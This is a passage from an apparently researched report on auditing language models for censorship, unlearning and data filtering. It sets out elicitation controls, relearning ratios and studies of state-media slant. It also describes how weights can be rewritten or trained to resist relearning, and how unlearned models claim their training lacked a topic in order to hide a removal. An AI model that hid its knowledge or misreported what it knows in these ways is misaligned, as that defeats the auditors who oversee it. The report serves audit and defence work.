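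Some of the missing words may have a simpler explanation. V3's prompt was a long piece of reasoning, and V3 may have responded by reviewing it, which would naturally produce words like "objective" and "suggestion". V3 also censors some of these topics itself, so its output isn't a neutral standard.

An omission is evidence of what the model knows only if the reasoning states the missing fact correctly and specifically, and the prompt didn't supply it. The model can then evidently produce the fact, but it may have left it out simply because answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and drop many details. The auditor therefore has to check how often the same model drops equally important facts on ordinary topics. The auditor should also run the downloaded weights, because Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service, where a filter could have changed what they received. When R1 refuses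 and leaves its reasoning empty, there is nothing to compare with the answer.

### Ordinary facts that models rarely or never state

Ordinary recall failures, in which a model has a fact but doesn't state it, can be extreme. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked three small models from Meta, Mistral and Google about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a particular book or married a particular person, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's activations whether an answer was correct.

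They measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer to a question with every wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher) / (all pairs)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. When Gekhman and colleagues ranked the answers by how likely Google's Gemma model was to write them, the correct one ranked higher in three pairs, so K was 0.375. The classifier ranked all eight pairs correctly, so its K was 1.

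On average, the classifier's scores were 40 percent higher than those of the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. So even 1,000 failures don't prove that a model lacks a fact.

Letting a model reason first can bring out some of this hidden knowledge. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) counted how many questions a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning nearly doubled that count for Qwen3-32B on one set of ordinary factual questions. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length still raised its single-attempt accuracy from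 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Recalling related facts also helped, but when the model made up such facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default the models don't reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. An auditor should therefore try this instruction before drawing conclusions from a model's failure to state a fact.

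A model that answers correctly after reasoning may also have deduced the fact instead of recalling it. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason, the models correctly answered questions about roughly 5 to 20 percent of the facts that had seemed missing from their weights. The rate was far higher for facts that were in the weights but that the models couldn't recall directly.

In Casademunt and colleagues' test, reasoning helped Qwen3-32B only slightly on censored topics. Its average answer stated 48.3 percent of the facts with reasoning and 44.9 percent without. In another study, reasoning helped the same model much more on ordinary facts, so poor recall may not be why it struggled with the censored ones. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different measures and the censored topics were mostly famous and so easy to recall.

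### How leading prompts create apparent knowledge

Elicitation can also make a model seem to know facts that it took from the prompt. Suppose an auditor has a list of ten facts about a village protest, and the model knows nothing about the protest. If the auditor asks how the police broke up the protest and how officials covered up the arrests, the question gives away four of the facts: there was a protest, the police broke it up, they arrested people, and officials covered up the arrests.

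Three more facts are typical of such protests: the cause was a land seizure, some people were injured, and censors deleted posts about the protest. Suppose the model guesses each of these half the time and otherwise doesn't mention it. The model has almost no chance of guessing the last three facts, which are the exact date, an organiser's name and the number of arrests.

| Kind of fact | Number on the list | Expected in one answer | Expected in ten pooled answers |
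|---|---|---|---|
| Given away by the question | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Typical of protests | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Specific | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5.5 (55%) | 7 (70%) |

The model appears to know 55 percent of the facts when scored on one answer and 70 percent when scored on ten, although it knows none. Pooling inflates the score because a typical fact only has to appear once, as long as no answer contradicts it. A fact with a 50 percent chance of appearing in each answer has a 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of appearing at least once in ten independent answers. Leaving out the four facts that the question gave away reduces the pooled score to three out of six, which is still 50 percent. The score is correctly zero only when we count the specific facts alone.

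Experiments confirm that models often accept what a question takes for granted. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested an Italian model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts. When the prompt presupposed a falsehood about a fact and asked about something else, the model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for between one and four. The difference is large, although the model is small and the set of facts is short.

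Some of the questions from Casademunt and colleagues have this problem. One is about why an incident in the Hong Kong metro in August 2019 became "a focal point for rumors and distrust", and the list of facts includes the lack of a transparent investigation, which a model could easily guess. The document method is also leading, because its prompt describes the previous reply as Party-approved and invites a different account. However, the 16 examples had nothing to do with China, and DeepSeek-R1 stated more facts with them than with the document, so leading prompts can't explain most of its improvement.

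### Controls for an elicitation test

The simplest precaution is to score only facts that the prompt didn't supply. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues removed statements that just repeated the question before testing whether the remaining facts in a model's reasoning helped it answer. An auditor can likewise remove from the reference list any fact stated or implied by the question, the examples or the opening words of the reply.

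The auditor should then run the same prompts on invented events. For each event, the auditor lists made-up facts, with the same mix of typical and specific items, and counts how many the model asserts. If the model confirms half of the typical facts about an invented protest, then confirming half of them about a real protest is not evidence of knowledge about it.

Models vary in how often they treat invented things as real. In *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, the largest Llama 3.1 model accepted 2.3 percent of the invented items in one test and 11.5 percent in another. The rates may be much higher with prompts designed to overcome refusals, so the auditor has to measure them again under each elicitation method.

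Invented items have to be new. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many fictional places and diseases have probably appeared in training data, so a model may recognise them. Its fictional items also exclude words from any natural language, since a multilingual model could read a meaning into them.

Invented events alone would be too easy a control, because a model may decline simply because a name looks strange. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses a more demanding set that combines invented countries such as Karvistan, real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu, and obscure questions about real places. One of the obscure questions is about the capital of Nauru, which has no official capital, so the auditor also needs to check that each control question about a real place has an answer.

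For a censorship audit, the frequency-matched controls can serve as the obscure questions. If elicitation raises accuracy from 20 to 35 percent on these controls and from 20 to 80 percent on the suspect topic, ordinary recall failure would account for roughly 15 of the topic's 60-point gain. The remaining 45 points would suggest that something specific to the topic had kept the model from stating what it knew. A similar rise on both would suggest ordinary recall failure.

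It also helps to run the prompts on a model that can't know the answers. For a recent event, this can be a model whose training ended before the event. For some biology topics, the auditor can use the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. Any facts such a model produces must come from the prompt, inference or guessing, so its score estimates what the elicitation method can produce without knowledge. This model should be about as capable as the suspect model, because a weaker one would be worse at inference.

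If the elicitation method involves training, the auditor has to repeat the controls afterwards. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how much more likely a model was to call real things real than invented ones. The difference fell from 0.938 to 0.620 after the model was trained on documents written confidently about things that don't exist. The model was still about 95 percent confident that the real things were real, but the average probability it gave to invented things being real rose from under 1 percent to about a third. Honesty training doesn't use documents of this kind and may do less harm, but an auditor can't assume that a fine-tuned model still rejects invented events as often as the original did.

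## Relearning tests for removed and suppressed knowledge

When no prompt brings out the missing facts, an auditor who has the weights can train the model a little further and see whether the facts return. Post-training usually hides knowledge by making a small change to the network, and further training tends to undo that change. A model that was never trained on a subject has to learn it from the start.

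*Lost but not erased* (2026) shows the effect in speech models. The researchers trained each model on one language and then switched to another, as happens to a child adopted abroad. The first language was German for some models and English for the controls. When the researchers later trained both groups on German, the models that had started with it learned faster.

### Choosing a measure

The simplest measure of relearning is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a target accuracy on the topic. The natural target is the accuracy of the same model without any filtering or suppression. An auditor of a commercial model seldom has that version, but can use an uncensored model of similar size instead.

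A step count means little by itself, because some models learn everything quickly. The auditor therefore needs a control topic that the model can't have learned, such as events after its training data ended or events the auditor invented, with questions of the same form and difficulty:

relearning ratio = (steps needed on the suspect topic) / (steps needed on the control topic)

If both topics start from similar accuracy, a ratio well below 1 suggests that the knowledge was already in the weights, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it wasn't. Frequency-matched controls are useful because retraining may also help a model recall ordinary rare facts.

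Speed is ambiguous when the retraining text contains the answers, because any model can memorise them. A safer design puts half of the facts in the retraining text and tests the model on the other half. These numbers are invented:

| | Accuracy before retraining | Afterwards, on facts in the text | Afterwards, on facts held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect topic | 10% | 80% | 65% |
| Invented events | 5% | 60% | 8% |

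The 60 percent for invented events is pure memorisation. The rise from 10 to 65 percent on the suspect topic can't be memorisation, because it was measured on facts held back from retraining. These facts have to be independent of the retraining facts, or the model may infer them. For example, it could estimate the date of an arrest from the date of the trial.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a careful version of the test for a model that has stopped using one of its two languages. The retraining text comes from passages used in the later one-language training but not in the original two-language training. The test then scores the model on 6,000 other passages it has not seen, leaving out the first token (a word or part of a word) of each sentence. An auditor of censorship could also leave out the first token, since the opening of a reply mostly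 shows whether the model will answer, and the later words show what it knows.

The form of the retraining text can matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had unlearned facts by retraining them on harmless text. In one case, text with similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few steps, while text on the same topic restored nothing even after many. An auditor who retrained a model only on news articles could therefore miss knowledge that questions and answers would have brought back.

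Retraining can also raise scores without restoring or teaching any facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false documents about the missing subject, expecting this to make the models more ignorant, but scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the test questions. Another control would therefore be to retrain a copy of the model on false text about the suspect topic and ignore any gain that also appears in that copy.

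### Models that never had the data

To learn how real ignorance behaves, researchers need a model that certainly never learned the topic. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, point out that training one from scratch is usually too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did train such models from scratch, so their 6.9-billion-parameter models are the best reference case available. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not its data was filtered. The filter removed about 8.4 percent of pretraining documents.

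O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of scientific text. They made four attempts, each taking about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models were still resistant to relearning after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier researchers had consistently undone post-training safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

Retraining on unrelated text separated the filtered models from the circuit-broken ones even more clearly. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the removed subject unchanged. Articles on other subjects can't supply the missing facts, so facts that return after such training must already have been in the weights. The same is true of the facts that returned after Casademunt and colleagues' honesty training.

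An auditor can also test a model by supplying the facts in the prompt, which takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. With the abstracts in the prompt, the filtered models did well and those with circuit breaking did badly. A model that only lacks data on a protest should be able to read an account of it and answer questions, so if it still refuses, the refusal needs another explanation. The difference between the filtered and circuit-broken models disappeared after retraining on the subject, when every model could use the abstracts, so the auditor should run this test before retraining.

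Multiple-choice questions can make a filtered model appear to have recovered knowledge. Because the original test rewarded tricks such as picking the longest option, O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter ones. The first left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second had the model judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. When they altered the filtered models' activations to draw out the right answers, scores rose on the first test but not on the second. They suspect the models had found a general way of guessing. A relearning test should therefore ask the model to supply names and dates itself.

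Better retraining might have worked in fewer than 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues say even that is not very much training in absolute terms. The models were also small, had no chat training and were retrained on science, so nobody knows whether ignorance of a political event would last as long.

### Why filtering out toxic text worked differently

Filtering training data has been much less reliable against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They also tested the models from one of these studies and found that the filtered models didn't consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

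They speculate that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without any precise information. A model that has never read an insult campaign can still assemble one from ordinary words. But a specific scientific fact appears in only a few documents, and a model can't reconstruct it from general knowledge of the language. This explanation fits both sets of results.

Relearning tests therefore suit audits for missing facts much better than audits for missing attitudes. If a model never criticises a government, a little retraining may produce criticism whether or not its original data contained any. Retraining is less likely to produce the date of a massacre or the name of a prisoner if the original data didn't include it.

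### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents from the training data leaves behind facts mentioned in passing elsewhere. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology.

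The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. These figures come from the original training, so they don't show how long relearning takes.

Rathi and Radford retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. A factor of 1.5 is too small for an auditor to identify the cause of a gap in an unfamiliar model.

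The shape of the learning curve was more informative. The unlearned model started much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, then improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. An auditor should test the model often during the first few dozen steps, because the final step count would not show this difference.

### Training that slows relearning

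The main objection to relearning tests is that a developer can deliberately make a topic hard to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with models of up to about one billion parameters, again using medicine as the topic. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 percent of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

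The table shows how many tokens of medical papers (in thousands) each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning on top of filtering, so their column combines the two.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
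| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

At the largest model size, DETER required about 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone. The DETER models had processed medical documents, but only in training meant to make them worse at those documents. In the smallest model, this training also made relearning harder when the medical documents stayed in the ordinary training data. Slow relearning is therefore no longer good evidence that a developer merely left the data out.

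The same table shows filtering failing after 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million. Model size may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which improves as soon as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. The unfiltered model they used for comparison had no extra training on such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which take longer to learn. An audit of missing knowledge should also test particular facts.

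A model's performance before retraining is a poor guide to how slowly it will relearn. Glarou and Jaggi trained two versions of their smallest model that differed only in how the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, kept its records. Compared with an unfiltered model, the loss on medical papers (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 10.99 higher in one version and 0.47 higher in the other. Both needed only about 1.6 times as much retraining as a model trained with plain filtering.

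A very high loss on medical questions may still be a sign that DETER was used. The largest DETER model's loss on these questions was 4.09 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 above for the document-filtered model. But token filtering alone raised the loss by 3.04, so a high loss could also come from thorough filtering.

The relearning ratio might be a better clue. Missing data wouldn't obviously make a model learn about a real protest much more slowly than about an invented one, so a ratio far above 1 would suggest that someone trained the model to resist the topic. Glarou and Jaggi compared different models, not topics within one model, so this use of the ratio is untested.

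### Rewriting the weights

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise the more fundamental objection that many different sets of weights can give identical answers but respond differently to further training. They changed the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' published models without changing the models' answers, then retrained them on questions about the missing subject.

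| Model | Accuracy on training questions after 293 updates | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, with weights rewritten to slow learning | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model learned the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model was trained on all of the removed documents, but it did slightly worse on new questions than the original filtered model.

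Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how O'Brien and colleagues represented the models. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It covered 293 updates, while the original tests ran for 10,000 steps. Accuracy on the training questions mostly measures memorisation, and on the other questions the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With only three runs of each model, chance could explain both that gap and part of the improvement.

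A second experiment is harder to dismiss, although it used a very small model, BERT-Tiny. After the researchers trained the model on a task and then removed the ability, it needed an average of 252 steps to relearn the task, compared with 75 for a version that had never trained on it. An auditor relying on relearning speed alone would have wrongly concluded that the second model was the one that had once had the ability.

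Comparing topics within one model should help with this problem, because a rewrite that slows the suspect model's learning in general would also slow it on the control topic, leaving the ratio roughly the same. The comparison wouldn't help against a method such as DETER, which targets a single topic. The auditor should also try several learning rates and training methods and use the fastest result, because a poor choice can make any model appear to lack the knowledge.

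### Traces that unlearning leaves

Fast relearning shows that a model had the knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish unlearning from a trained refusal. Unlearning often leaves other traces. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found supposedly erased knowledge in the weights of small networks. The knowledge resurfaced even when the researchers retrained the networks on other data, because the networks tended to return to their original way of storing it. The researchers have yet to test this on the larger models that people use.

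Peleg and colleagues looked for traces of knowledge by comparing a model's activations for a question about, say, Harry Potter with those for the same question without the identifying names. In ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but scattered for authors that researchers had invented. After unlearning, models with more scattered activations were less likely to give the forgotten answers when shown examples in the prompt. This correlation was moderate (about −0.5), and it could reverse for other ways of recovering knowledge.

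The first result may be partly due to the choice of topics. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the invented authors are mostly unrelated, so activations for questions about them might scatter even in a model that knew them well. An auditor would need to compare a suspect event with an invented one whose details are just as closely related.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, measured which multiple-choice option a model's activations mark as correct. When models hid answers they knew, the method found the right option 70 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 percent for questions they couldn't answer. After unlearning, the method did no better than on questions the model had never been able to answer, so it didn't distinguish unlearned facts from never-learned ones.

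Dingeto accepts that light retraining can bring back some of the unlearned facts, so relearning tests and activation tests complement each other. If the activations show no sign of an answer but the answer returns after brief retraining on other material, unlearning is the most likely explanation. Circuit breaking is an exception, because the answers could still be read from the activations of a circuit-broken model that Dingeto tested.

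The wording of a model's replies can be misleading. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested three unlearning methods on three models. They remark that an unlearned model's replies most often cite the limits of its training data or knowledge, as if it had never learned about the subject. The remark comes from their description of a list of refusal phrases, so it is weaker evidence than a count would be. But it fits how some of the methods work. One rewards the model for saying that it doesn't know, and another makes its activations resemble those for questions it really can't answer.

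A statement such as "my training data doesn't cover this" is therefore not evidence of a gap in the data. Au and colleagues also found that hiding an answer doesn't hide which topic the developer targeted. In one set of tests, the models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, but the pattern of refusals still revealed most of the forgotten questions. The refusals spread to related questions that no one had asked the model to forget. An auditor can check for this pattern by comparing how often the model says it doesn't know about a person who may have been targeted with how often it says so about equally obscure people.

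### What developers have disclosed

Sometimes the developer has said that it filtered the data. OpenAI's model card for the open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) disclosed that it had used filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, in particular hazardous biosecurity material, from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements from several leading developers and found that none of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Such a disclosure is good evidence that the omission was intended, but it doesn't show the extent of the gap.

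Good performance on a topic doesn't rule out filtering, particularly when the test measures a skill. Much of hacking, for example, is ordinary programming and knowledge of how computers work, which a model could learn from other text even if its developer removed material on cyberattacks. Removing reports of a protest would probably leave a clearer gap, because the model can't infer the names and dates from what it knows about other protests.

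### Telling filtering from scarcity

The missing facts were probably absent from the training data if they don't return after brief retraining, the relearning ratio is close to 1, and the model readily answers questions about a supplied account. But these tests can't show whether a developer removed the facts, because training adjusts the weights only in response to the text the model receives. Neither a document that a filter deleted nor one that nobody wrote affects the weights.

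Rosati and colleagues state this mathematically. Let D be a random sample of documents that a filter removes completely, and Θ the weights after training. If the remaining text is statistically independent of D, then

I(D; Θ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The weights therefore reveal nothing about the deleted sample. In practice, however, the remaining text isn't independent of the filter's rule, which decided where the text on a subject stops. The edges of a gap can therefore contain evidence that its centre doesn't.

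The edge was sharp in Rathi and Radford's filtered models. They scored near chance on two medical exams, but with token filtering, scores dropped slightly on biology and not at all on more distant subjects. Glarou and Jaggi found a more gradual edge with document filtering. In their largest model, the loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general knowledge.

A developer's choice of sources would usually leave a different pattern. Suppose a model knows nothing about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. If its developer hadn't collected Hong Kong newspapers, the model should also know little about the city's typhoons, court cases and local elections that year. If it knows these well, the developer probably had the newspapers and something removed the articles about the protests.

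The gap may follow the filter's keywords. A filter that deletes every document containing both "Tiananmen" and "1989" would also delete some architectural histories of the square, but it would miss an account of the killings that used a euphemism. The resulting mix of knowledge and ignorance would be hard to explain by a scarcity of training data. The auditor should run the relearning test before looking for gaps that follow keywords, because trained refusals can also begin abruptly at particular words.

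A gap with sharp boundaries could come from government censors rather than the developer. Censors also delete text by topic and keyword, and a model trained only on what remains will have the same gap. Asking about the topic in other languages can help tell the two apart. If the model knows plenty about Hong Kong from English sources but nothing about the protests in either English or Chinese, censorship of Chinese websites can't fully explain the gap.

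An auditor can settle the question more directly with records of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open datasets with published procedures for selecting and cleaning the text. The auditor can apply such a procedure to articles about the suspect topic and see which ones it rejects. If the original collection is also available, the auditor can count the relevant documents before and after filtering to see how many were removed.

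Even then, the developer may not have meant to remove that topic. For the last stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues compared a simple list of forbidden words with a two-step filter, in which a trained classifier reviewed the documents the list flagged. The list alone removed 9.36 percent of the documents and the two-step filter removed 4.96 percent, so the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents acceptable. An auditor who finds that a filter deleted articles about a protest should check which words triggered it, since a list aimed at weapons or violence could have removed the articles by accident.

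## Separating inherited slant from trained slant

A model can have all the relevant facts and still give only a government's account of them. Its developer may have trained it to do so, as one might naturally suspect of Qwen models that steer their answers to questions that earlier versions refused to answer. But the model may also have picked up the slant from ordinary text.

If many Chinese web pages about the Communist Party repeat the Party's own phrases, a model pretrained on them becomes more likely to use those phrases when someone asks about the Party in Chinese. The developer may not know the pages are in the training data.

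The main evidence comes from Waight and colleagues, who published six linked studies in *Nature* in May 2026.

### State-scripted text in the training data

Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages, and counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

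Overall, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents matched. The rate was similar for pages about football or the weather, but between 3 and 24 percent for pages that named political leaders or institutions. Pages about plenums of the Party's Central Committee had the highest rate.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would keep most of the state's wording. In UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*, co-author Brandon Stewart describes how the phrases spread through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary web text.

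In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for a general audience published by Good Authority, the researchers describe state-produced news as 41 times more common in such data than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares state-news passages copied anywhere on the web with only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. The ratio was 12 when the researchers also looked for text copied from Wikipedia.

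### Testing what a model has read

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, but a phrase-completion test can show whether a model has seen a particular text. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 that were typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's ending nearly matched the real one.

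Five commercial models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, and at least as many of these as of the other phrases. Good guessing probably doesn't explain this, because the state phrases were harder to predict. The test shows that a model has seen the wording, possibly in a repost, but it doesn't show that this affected the model's answers.

An auditor could use the same test to look for filtering. If a model completes distinctive sentences from a banned account of the Tiananmen killings, the developer's filter evidently missed some copies. A failure to complete them would be weak evidence of filtering, because models complete only a small share of even common phrases.

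Newer models complete more of the phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the researchers' companion website. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test, because the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write four times as much. Comparing state phrases with other phrases within one model is therefore more reliable than comparing old models with new ones.

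### What the Llama experiment isolates

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on three sets of Chinese documents. The table shows how each version answered one question after training on 64,000 documents.

| Added text | Reason for including it | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
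|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text | Shows the effect of learning from any Chinese text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and from the same years as the scripted ones | Shows the effect of state-controlled news in general | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
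| Scripted articles | Shows the effect of the government's own wording | No, a democratic country |

Every version then received the same fine-tuning on general instructions in English, so differences in post-training can't explain the different answers. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model. After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect.

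The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result because both sets cover the same events under the same media controls, so the subject matter can't explain it. The gap between state news and random web pages is harder to interpret. The researchers matched the web pages to the scripted articles only by length, so some of that gap could come from training on political text of any kind. Independent Chinese-language reports on the same events, perhaps from Taiwan, would have been a useful fourth set.

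Added pretraining also differs from training a model from scratch. The text a model is trained on last influences it most, and the last Chinese text in this experiment was thousands of documents of a single kind. In normal training, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other pages. The experiment shows that state text can produce a slant without any topic-specific post-training, but not how large the slant would be in a commercial model. A better test would be to train models from scratch with and without the matching documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, but Waight's team considered this too expensive.

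### Commercial models and press freedom

If commercial models learned from this text, they should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages, without knowing which answer came from which prompt. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China, compared with 52.8 percent, which is close to chance, on other questions.

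AI judges found the same pattern in four models, with figures ranging from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Party that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

People may write more warmly about their own country, with or without state control. Waight and colleagues therefore examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to favour the government more in the national language than in English. Where it was freest, they favoured the government about equally in both languages or less in the national language. Answers to questions about the United States and China in the same 37 languages didn't follow this pattern, so those languages don't produce warmer answers about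 everything.

This is still a correlation. Some of the countries with the least press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, also have languages with little text online, and any single source could dominate a small collection.

The models in the *Nature* paper are now obsolete, so the team repeated the tests. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every one was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. *Cross-National Audit* found that the link with press freedom persists. Both audits exclude any question that the model refused in either language. In the 37-country test, this removed 33.6 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions and 2.5 percent of GPT-5.5's. The excluded questions may be the ones where a developer's control is strictest.

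Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and argue that state influence on training text best explains all six results together. This is convincing for the Western models. A company might train its model to please one government, but it is hard to see why OpenAI and Anthropic would both train their models to favour governments with unfree media, each in the language of its own country.

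### What censorship leaves behind

Those studies mostly measured text that the Chinese state had added. Censors also delete text, and writers leave things out to avoid trouble. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* calls the text that remains "sanitized content" and tests whether it affects seven Western models.

The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects (including 500 political prisoners) and 491 ordinary nouns. They asked about each one ten times in the Simplified characters used in mainland China and ten times in Traditional characters, keeping the words and grammar the same.

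To score the answers, the researchers trained a classifier called CensorshipDetector on articles from Chinese Wikipedia and from Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia that must follow censorship rules. It identified the source of new encyclopedia articles 99.98 percent of the time, but it could have relied on each site's style. On news articles it was right 91 percent of the time, labelling 93 percent of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87 percent of Chinese-language *New York Times* articles as uncensored. These outlets also differ in style, so the score measures resemblance to censored sources and can't show that a censor removed anything.

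The table shows whether significantly more answers looked censored in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional.

| Model | Sensitive subjects | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o mini | No | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No |

Only GPT-4o and the two Gemini models showed the pattern expected from censorship. Llama's answers differed on ordinary nouns too, so something other than censorship may be responsible. The Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with many Traditional answers that looked censored but almost no Simplified ones.

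The paper nevertheless reports censorship bias in all seven models, because the researchers counted a significant result on any one of several measures as bias. One measure was the difference in refusals between Traditional and Simplified Chinese, and a difference in either direction counted. The models refused more often in Traditional Chinese (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850).

When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, the sample answer mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When they asked in Traditional Chinese, it described camps, surveillance and pressure on Uyghurs to give up their religion. An auditor could easily mistake this difference for trained suppression, because the model has the facts but leaves them out when prompted in Simplified Chinese.

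### Comparing the language with the developer

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested the effects of language and developer together. They had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues, in English and in Chinese. An AI judge then classified each text as positive, neutral or negative. Each model's net score is the percentage of positive texts minus the percentage of negative ones.

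| Model | China issues in English | China issues in Chinese | Change | Change on US issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +35.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +17.2 | +4.9 |
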